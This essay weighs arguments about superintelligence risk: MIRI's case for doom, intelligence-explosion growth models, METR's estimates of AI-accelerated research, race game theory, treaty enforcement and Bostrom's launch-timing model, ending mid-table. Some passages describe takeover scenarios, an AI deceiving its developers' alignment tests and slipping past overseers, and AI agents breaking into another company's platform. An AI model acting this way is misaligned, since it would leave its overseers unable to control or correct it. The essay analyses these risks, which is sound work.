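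Critics complain that the argument relies on analogies. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use vague theory and lengthy parables instead of setting out their premises clearly. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, but the point about training doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution, because rewarding good behaviour doesn't determine why a system behaves well. Neither argument shows how likely training is to produce unintended goals. Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, but it is a single case, and nobody was directing it.

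Goertzel (2010) attacked an earlier version of the argument in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, writing that he had never seen a clear logical case for it and had to construct one himself. In his reconstruction, an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly. It would then probably be one of the vast majority of possible minds that do not fit human values well enough to keep people happy or alive. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

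The premise about possible minds is the easiest to doubt, because developers do not choose minds at random. If their methods strongly favour a small set of friendly minds, it hardly matters how many other minds are possible. MIRI still relies on something like this premise when it says that most possible goals would be very bad for people, and compares the future to a lottery in which most tickets lose.

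There is a better reason now than in 2010 to think that AI developers start from something close to a human mind, or to many human minds at once. They begin by training today's leading models to predict enormous amounts of human writing. A model cannot predict how a nurse would comfort a patient, or how a judge would explain a prison sentence, without learning a good deal about what people value. On this view, further training only has to bring out the decent minds, which is much easier than specifying human values from scratch.

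MIRI replies that a system can answer an ethics test correctly without having human values. To predict human writing well, a model must be able to imitate cruelty and ambition as well as kindness. The agents that broke into another company's platform in July had also learned from human writing. Developers may come to depend less on such writing. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and it surpassed every human player within three days. If developers train future systems mostly by trial and error on difficult tasks, any values the systems picked up from human writing might not survive.

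The argument from human data gives a specific reason why a system's goals might be close to ours, which makes it hard to be confident in a figure above 90 per cent. It does not show that the risk is small, because many people with ordinary human values have done terrible things once they had enough power.

### One chance to get it right

Developers get today's models to work by trial and error. MIRI's fourth premise is that this method fails when the first serious mistake could kill everyone. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Before the craft enters the atmosphere, engineers can only approximate the conditions it will face, and NASA's Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its engineers failed to anticipate something.

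MIRI argues that practising on weaker systems would teach developers little about how a system capable of seizing power would behave. A system that has no chance of seizing power may behave well whatever its goals are, just as nobody can find out whether a politician would abuse power by watching them play a board game. Developers would therefore get their first real test only with a system that could succeed.

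MIRI also thinks that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. It imagines something at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times quicker. It expects the superintelligence to reduce these delays by planning carefully and by using very small devices or microbes, which can run experiments much faster.

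But this scenario assumes a large gap in capability between the machine and everyone else. If each generation of AI were only a little more capable than the last, the first system able to attempt a takeover might be barely capable of one. It would probably fail, and people would get a second try, with help from AI systems almost as capable as the attacker. MIRI doesn't expect such gradual progress, because it thinks AI becomes vastly better than people at a skill almost as soon as it can perform it at all. In the comments on *The Problem* at the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding, among other things, and someone conceded in reply that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic".

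Some danger would remain even if progress were slow. Cappelen and colleagues point out that overseers would have to keep succeeding for thousands of years, and small risks add up. If the risk were one in a thousand each year, a figure invented for illustration, the risk over a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. But slow progress would give people time to notice mistakes and reduce the yearly risk. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger if an intelligence explosion is coming.

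### How fast AI could improve

Thorstad thinks the case for an intelligence explosion is weak. He grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but criticizes the claim that they would then improve at an accelerating rate and far surpass people.

Exponential growth is often too slow to produce a singularity. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent growth a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. Many defenders of the singularity therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

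Growth like that would have to continue through many doublings, and rapid growth often stops. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model extended the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect a peak of around 11 billion.

Thorstad also argues that research tends to get harder because people find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but only because companies put vastly more people and money into chip research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI research to get harder too. He argues that predicting an intelligence explosion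 is an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied, though he does not say an explosion is impossible.

Some relevant evidence has appeared since he wrote. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks this autumn studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

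According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

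This counts against Thorstad to some extent. If AI research were simply running out of easy ideas, progress should have slowed. Instead, the feedback loop that Good described now seems to be working at one of the leading companies. The finding also points to a weakness in Thorstad's examples. Drug companies and chip makers had to hire and train more people when research became harder, whereas an AI company can run many copies of its own successful model as researchers.

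But an explosion would require the pace to keep rising, and METR has measured only one doubling, over about a year. At twice the speed, Thorstad's thousandfold increase would take ten years instead of twenty. The finding is also consistent with ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic may be getting less from each hour of research and making up for it with an enormous number of AI hours, as the chip companies did by employing more people. The pace will keep rising only if AI labour grows faster than the problems get harder, and nobody has shown that it will.

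The estimate may also not hold more broadly. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so, as Lorica notes, it may not apply to more complex work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

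The speed of progress also doesn't show what goals the resulting systems will have. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, even though METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Faster progress would bring both medicines and dangers sooner. It matters for the default argument mainly because it leaves less time to find and correct mistakes.

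Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AI systems, each only about as intelligent as a person, run much of the economy and control many weapons. Conflict between those systems and people could end in disaster without an intelligence explosion, so Thorstad's argument about growth does not apply to this scenario.

### Harm from machines that do as they are told

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even if developers solved alignment completely, because people could use it to discover cheap and easy ways to kill almost everyone. He calls such a discovery a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one today, but Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that one exists and could be found.

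Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse. But armies, and some idealists, will want systems that don't refuse, and people who have a copy of a model can often remove its refusals. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it took only a few hundred dollars to make one openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to cause a pandemic.

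Some people would want such help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. By one historian's account, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and Nielsen thinks they would have been much worse if the cult had been more competent.

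The best reply, according to Nielsen, is that people would deal with such threats as they always have. Governments would control laboratory equipment, companies would screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and everyone would have superintelligence to help with defence. He accepts that this would work for a while, but he worries that dangers could arrive faster than institutions can adapt, and that defence may be harder than attack.

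One of his own examples gives some grounds for hope. Scientists had begun work towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. When they realised that such bacteria could spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions, many of them publicly gave up the work before anyone had been harmed. But a single careless or malicious group could cause a disaster by ignoring such a warning, and superintelligence would give many more people the ability to do so.

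Nielsen grants that the underlying danger is scientific knowledge, whatever its source. People might find a recipe for ruin without superintelligence, so part of this risk would exist anyway. But he thinks superintelligence could quickly discover what people would otherwise take centuries to find, or might never find.

Obedient machines could also make a few people far too powerful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Once AI does most AI research, even a small lead could grow until no rival could catch up. The leader could then use AI to design weapons that destroy other countries' defences with little loss to itself. This view assumes that the builders can control their machine, so better alignment would make this outcome more likely unless something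 also prevented them from using it to rule everyone else.

It is far from certain that a lead would be so decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence, and others' view that spies would soon erase any lead. But the paper adds that governments might attack early in a crisis merely because they feared a rival was about to win.

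People could also lose control without a takeover, by handing one job after another to machines. Amadori and colleagues list this as one way humanity might permanently lose control. Each step could make sense to the company or ministry that took it. By the end, governments would no longer need people as workers, soldiers or taxpayers, and might largely ignore what people want.

Amadori and colleagues also describe a less extreme "replacement" view, on which AI takes over many jobs but people remain owners and consumers and civilisation carries on. Retired people in democracies are an encouraging example, since they do little paid work but still have plenty of political influence. They keep that influence because they can vote and governments obey election results, but nobody knows whether that would last if machines ran the government.

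### From barriers to a probability

Cappelen and colleagues turn the question round and ask how people might survive. They identify four barriers:

- Scientific obstacles keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason.

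Humanity survives if at least one barrier holds, so the probability of doom is the probability that all four fail. Doom here means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. To calculate its probability, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that the first barrier fails by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*, and so on. If each chance is 50 per cent, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent, and it rises to about 66 per cent if each chance is 90 per cent.

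The words "given that the first has failed" matter because the barriers may not fail independently. Somebody who judges each of the four barriers separately, gives each a 50 per cent chance of failing and multiplies gets a 6 per cent probability of doom, but this assumes independence. If the barriers always fail together or hold together, the probability is 50 per cent. If each barrier has a 90 per cent chance of failing, the probability of doom is 66 per cent with independent failures and 90 per cent when the barriers always fail or hold together.

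The failures seem likely to be somewhat correlated, because a system that is good at deceiving people could use that skill both to pass its developers' alignment tests and to get past its overseers. If the first of the four barriers has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and each failure raises the chance of the next to 70, 80 and then 90 per cent, the chance that all four fail is about 25 per cent.

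The success of one barrier can also cause another to fail. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. A frightening accident in 2030 might have led to a ban and saved humanity.

Apart from any correlation between the barriers, the result depends on how they are divided. Another list might combine alignment and oversight into one barrier, or add a fifth. If each barrier has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the probability of doom is 12.5 per cent with three barriers and about 3 per cent with five, even if the actual risk is the same. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that even fairly conservative estimates put the probability of doom at 5 per cent or more. That conclusion is reasonable if their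 inputs are, but those inputs are still guesses.

Their total also includes the chance that science or a ban prevents extremely powerful AI from appearing. Somebody deciding whether to build superintelligence needs a slightly different number, one that assumes it has been built and only alignment and oversight remain as barriers.

| Chance that each barrier fails | Doom overall | Doom once extremely powerful AI exists |
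|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 81% |

Someone who starts from even odds and quotes a 6 per cent chance of doom therefore believes that doom is 25 per cent likely if extremely powerful AI is built. As before, extinction has a value of 0, a secure future without superintelligence has a value of 1, and every kind of doom counts as extinction. Building is then net bad unless the good outcome is worth more than about 1.33, or more than about 5.3 if the chance of doom is 81 per cent. These thresholds are too low if some of the survivors live badly, and in one of the survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe, people live in a kind of wildlife refuge on an Earth that machines control.

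## The case that it cannot be prevented

Many opponents of prevention think a ban on dangerous research, one of the four barriers that Cappelen and colleagues list, is bound to fail. People can hold this view without thinking superintelligence is safe. Vinge, for example, counted human extinction among the possible results and still thought nobody could prevent superintelligence.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge wrote, "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring such a strong competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

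Kurzweil, replying to Joy, added that there is no single project to close down. Nanotechnology, his main example, comes from a general trend towards smaller devices, which many teams pursue for different reasons. He also called giving up technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". But he accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He and Joy therefore agreed that people can give up some technology, but disagreed about how much to give up.

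Today's version of the argument is usually about China. If the United States stops and China doesn't, China wins, and the same holds in reverse. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, and any agreement between them will collapse. A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that if America stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China", in a passage quoted by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

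### Impossible, unlikely or too costly

People who say that superintelligence cannot be prevented may mean that nothing could stop it, that probably nothing will, or that stopping it would require giving up too much.

Vinge's wording commits him to the claim that nothing could stop it, which is very hard to defend. His argument from competition explains why a country that abstains alone will be overtaken, but not why all the leading countries couldn't abstain together. The argument also fits badly with his supposition that every government is in deadly fear of superintelligence, because governments that afraid of it wouldn't see much advantage in getting it first.

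The claim that probably nothing will stop it is more plausible. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for the treaty they drafted. But believing that nothing will stop it can help make that true. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has suggested he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. If enough powerful people reason this way, their shared belief will be the only reason the prediction comes true.

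*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, dismisses relinquishment as a "utopian fantasy" and adds that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". The second objection is a reason not to want a ban, rather than a reason to think one is impossible, and it has to be weighed against the harm the ban would prevent. A reader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent it.

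Even if superintelligence is inevitable, it may do more harm than good, and people could still influence how it arrives. Vinge himself said that people have the freedom to set the "initial conditions", as someone who triggers an avalanche might influence its course, though he warned that the right nudge might not be obvious.

Even if superintelligence is inevitable, it could still be delayed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and the economy, concludes that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but finds no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades. If that is right, Sanders and Casar's permanent ban will probably fail at some point, but Amodei's extra year or two of alignment work would still be possible.

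### The race as a game

Roussel and colleagues test whether racing is in each country's interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If control is lost, both states get −C, regardless of which was responsible.

Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution. It can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. Each state's expected payoff is

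**P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]**

where s is its own level of safety and r is its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins about 82 per cent of the time at the level of technological uncertainty in the paper's main example. When C is 1, racing against a rival that pauses is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57. The table gives one state's payoffs, calculated from the formula, for three values of C.

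| Cost of lost control (C) | This state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 5 | Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| 5 | Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| 20 | Pause | 0.50 | −2.27 |
| 20 | Race | −1.76 | −2.58 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. People who call the race unstoppable have this situation in mind. When C is 5, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, so the outcome depends on whether the two can trust each other. When C is 20, a state should pause whatever its rival does. Above about 1.6, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause, and above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races.

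On this scale, a C of 1.6 means that the gap between losing and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. Most people would give extinction a much higher C. Governments may not. Rendall and colleagues quote another source's point that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing was worse than risking nuclear war.

Sharing the benefits would make restraint easier. If the loser received 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the threshold for a stable mutual pause would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. A large gap in capability can make restraint harder, because a state that is far ahead may want to pause while the one behind races to overtake it.

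The model's assumptions favour pausing, because a state that pauses can still win the whole prize, with no risk of disaster if it does. They also tie the speed gained by racing to the danger, so no state can race both fast and safely, though governments may well believe that they can. If a government thought racing gave the same head start with only a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, C would have to be about 38, not 1.6, before it preferred to keep a mutual pause. Whether governments will cooperate therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they think superintelligence is, and people who disagree about the danger will tend also to disagree about whether a ban is feasible.

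Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. This is weak evidence, since a government can sign a declaration and keep racing. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out elections, among other things, and they expect that adding more competitors would make restraint harder.

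### Whether China is racing

The think tank's commentator also pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. If the Chinese government joined a ban, it would have to stop Alibaba from carrying out this plan.

A company's plan does not amount to a national race, though. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell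 powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is. Their evidence counts against the claim that it is too late to avoid a race, but it doesn't show that China would sign a treaty.

### Technologies that people gave up

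People do not always build whatever would give them an advantage. The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases of restraint, and its report *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. People had strong incentives to pursue all three, but held back or went ahead cautiously. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

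Geoengineering may rival AI in value, but the benefits of a cooler planet are spread across many countries, so a country that holds back does not fall behind its rivals. Countries that turned against nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, while others went on building reactors. Researchers who avoid challenge trials can usually get their answer from an ordinary trial, though it takes longer. Human cloning, which many countries ban, offers little money and no military power. A government that gave up superintelligence would give up far more, and would worry about its own security if a rival did not do the same.

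Weapons are a closer match. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme after signing it. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from it. One is that a plan that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to that country's rivals. Another is that a new technology can briefly make ambitious controls politically possible, though most fail.

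Rivals have managed less ambitious agreements. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) points to the Soviet and American limits on strategic arms and to the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases the parties could check one another. But the superpowers were limiting weapons they already had, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals with others, whereas nobody has a substitute for superintelligence unless today's AI tools turn out to be good enough.

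The closest economic parallel to AI may be the Industrial Revolution. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reports that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial technologies abroad, but England was trying to stop others from copying machines that already worked. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than its spread, because once it exists, other countries can copy the design and see what it is good for. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so England's failure is less discouraging. The same essay adds that countries that flout international rules do not usually attract innovators, but this does little to reassure when China already has companies close behind the leaders.

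These cases show that people have given up valuable technologies before. But none of those technologies had AI's combination of commercial value, military value and number of organisations already working on it, so the cases don't show that restraint is likely this time.

### Checking and enforcing a ban

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty assuming that the United States and China would not trust each other. Each country could use its own intelligence services to look for cheating. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track, because only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would at first need regular access to data centres to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Devices built into the chips might later reduce the need for visits.

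Research is harder to police than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so officials could interview them and protect those who report violations. A ban has to cover research because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today, the treaty's upper limit, would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, which is too little for the treaty to monitor. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware in the long run. A ban like this could delay superintelligence, but it is unlikely to last forever.

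The coalition would first use export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country that refused to join. If those failed, members could turn to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its AI research. That threat is credible against a small country but much less so against China or the United States, the two main parties. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, although either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

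Gan tries to calculate how long an agreement of this kind could hold. In the model, the leading country is six months ahead when both stop making their models more capable. If the follower cheated, it would need 12 months to draw level. That is twice the original gap, because the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less and less to copy as it catches up. (Scher and colleagues think an American pause without China would buy only about six months.)

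But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a cheat could move faster each month. After two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend watching its rival, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring would cost more than cooperation was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If each country also committed to safety research that the other could verify, the agreement would last 25.5 months.

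These figures come from an invented scenario, as Gan says, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The direction is more believable than the number, because a pause gets harder to police if chips keep accumulating. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which might leave anyone breaking the pause needing a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI.

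That choice limits one of the drawbacks Scher and colleagues concede, the loss of benefits from AI, but not the loss of America's lead or the risk that governments would abuse their power to track researchers and supervise data centres. They reply that the danger of authoritarian rule is greater without an agreement, since perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. This is a good answer if those people could control it, but if nobody could, as Scher and colleagues fear, the danger would be extinction rather than dictatorship. Their stronger point is that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict what scientists publish about nuclear research. But AI chips have far more uses than enriched uranium, so inspectors would see much more of ordinary business.

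### When a pause does harm

Kurzweil feared that abandoning broad areas of technology would drive the work underground and leave it to less responsible people, such as terrorists. Terrorists would struggle to hide thousands of specialised chips and the power supply to run them. A rival government could hide them much more easily, or might never have agreed to stop.

Gan's model shows how restraint by one country could then backfire. Two of the rules Gan tests, a monthly limit on risk and a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research, make the leader's own development safer but raise the risk for the world as a whole if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader mainly towards the end, when the follower can catch up with very capable but less safe systems of its own. This is a serious objection to some rules that would bind only American companies, but a much weaker one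 to a treaty that binds both countries, which Scher and colleagues want.

A pause could also cause AI progress to jump suddenly when it ends. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training better models, and the capacity for research doubles every year. After a five-year pause, research would therefore restart 32 times as fast as when it stopped. Society would have much less time to adjust to each new generation of AI than if progress had never paused.

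Defenders of a pause can answer that researchers would use those years to make AI safer. Under Gan's assumptions, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Governments could also limit chip production or let development resume gradually, but they would need to be in control when the pause ended. If the agreement collapsed because one side had cheated, both sides would probably restart as fast as they could, with all the chips they had saved up.

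A government that waits for clearer evidence of danger may get it, but a ban will then be harder to enforce. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because companies went on to build more powerful models that did no significant harm and taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. The paper appeared in June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a model, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train next, and by then there would be more chips to find.

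## The case that forgoing superintelligence would cost more

Even a perfectly enforced ban might be a mistake, because people would go on dying of disease and old age while it lasted. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk would be worth taking to save them. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper shocked readers who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom still believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction, but he argues that the danger may be worth accepting.

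About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since nearly everyone alive today will be dead within decades.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. Somebody who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy, but a patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live without surgery. Like the earlier patient with two years left, this patient may therefore have good reason to accept a serious risk of dying in the operation.

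The comparison fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Every person will die, but humanity continues through its children, and a failed launch would kill them too. Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view that considers only people alive today, and leaves future generations for later work. Even for individuals, the heart patient is an extreme case, because the average person has about 40 years left, which is plenty of time to look for a safer approach.

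### How much risk a longer life is worth

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately, while after a successful one medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of healthy people that age die each year, and at that rate people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

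Let x be the probability of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97 per cent. This is the earlier break-even formula with 1,400 for the good outcome, 40 for the baseline and 0 for the bad outcome.

The general version covers other death rates, and lives that get better as well as longer:

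**x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)**

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. Doubling the quality of life raises the limit only from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent, because the extra years alone already make it so high. Quality matters more when the gain in years is small. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if quality also doubled.

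The inequality compares only average lifespans and rests on very strong assumptions. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he does not conclude that a 97 per cent chance of extinction is acceptable.

The most important assumption is that superintelligence would stop ageing. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But if it could not stop ageing, the limit would be closer to 33 per cent than to 97. It would also have to work quickly. In Bostrom's model, death rates fall on the day superintelligence is launched. Yet he expects AI just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach the whole world. Treatments invented by a superintelligence might face some of the same delays.

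The inequality also does not account for who gets the extra years. Suppose only a tenth of people could get the treatment, while the rest lived another 40 years as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so the limit would still be 77 per cent, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

Many people would also value their thousandth year less than their next one. As Bostrom says, few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. His later models allow for this by using a formula from health economics, which values a life 35 times as long at about 14 times as much. On its own, that lowers the limit on acceptable risk only from 97 to 93 per cent. But nobody has ever chosen between lives that last for centuries, so the formula may not hold for them. Someone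 who thinks 1,400 more years would be only twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of at most 50 per cent.

Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a life is complete after about seventy years and further years add little. He suspects that long lives seem unattractive because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, which rejuvenation could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that they would accept the risk of developing superintelligence. People who won't give up two months for excellent health may not want to risk all their remaining time.

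Bostrom points out that an even higher probability of misalignment could be tolerable if some people would survive a misaligned superintelligence. This assumes that the survivors' lives would be worth living. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest tolerable probability would fall to about 49 per cent.

### When to launch

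Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but some people whose lives it could have extended will die during the wait. Bostrom models a remaining life expectancy of 40 years as a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

Suppose the risk of failure is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth every year. Launching now gives each person an 80 per cent chance of reaching the long life. In a year the risk will be 18 per cent, so a launch will have an 82 per cent chance of success, but only 97.5 per cent of today's people will still be alive, which leaves each person's chance at about 80 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, waiting a year raises each person's chance from 50 to about 54 per cent. If it starts at 5 per cent, waiting lowers the chance from 95 to about 93 per cent, so launching now is better.

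This leaves out deaths after the launch and the value of the year spent waiting. Bostrom's full model includes both. If people launch after t years, their expected remaining life is

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁**

where p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls, about 0.105 for a tenth a year. The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. To find the best date, Bostrom sets the derivative of E(t) to zero. The answer is to launch once the risk has fallen to

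**(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

The table gives this threshold, calculated from his formula, and some of the waiting times listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
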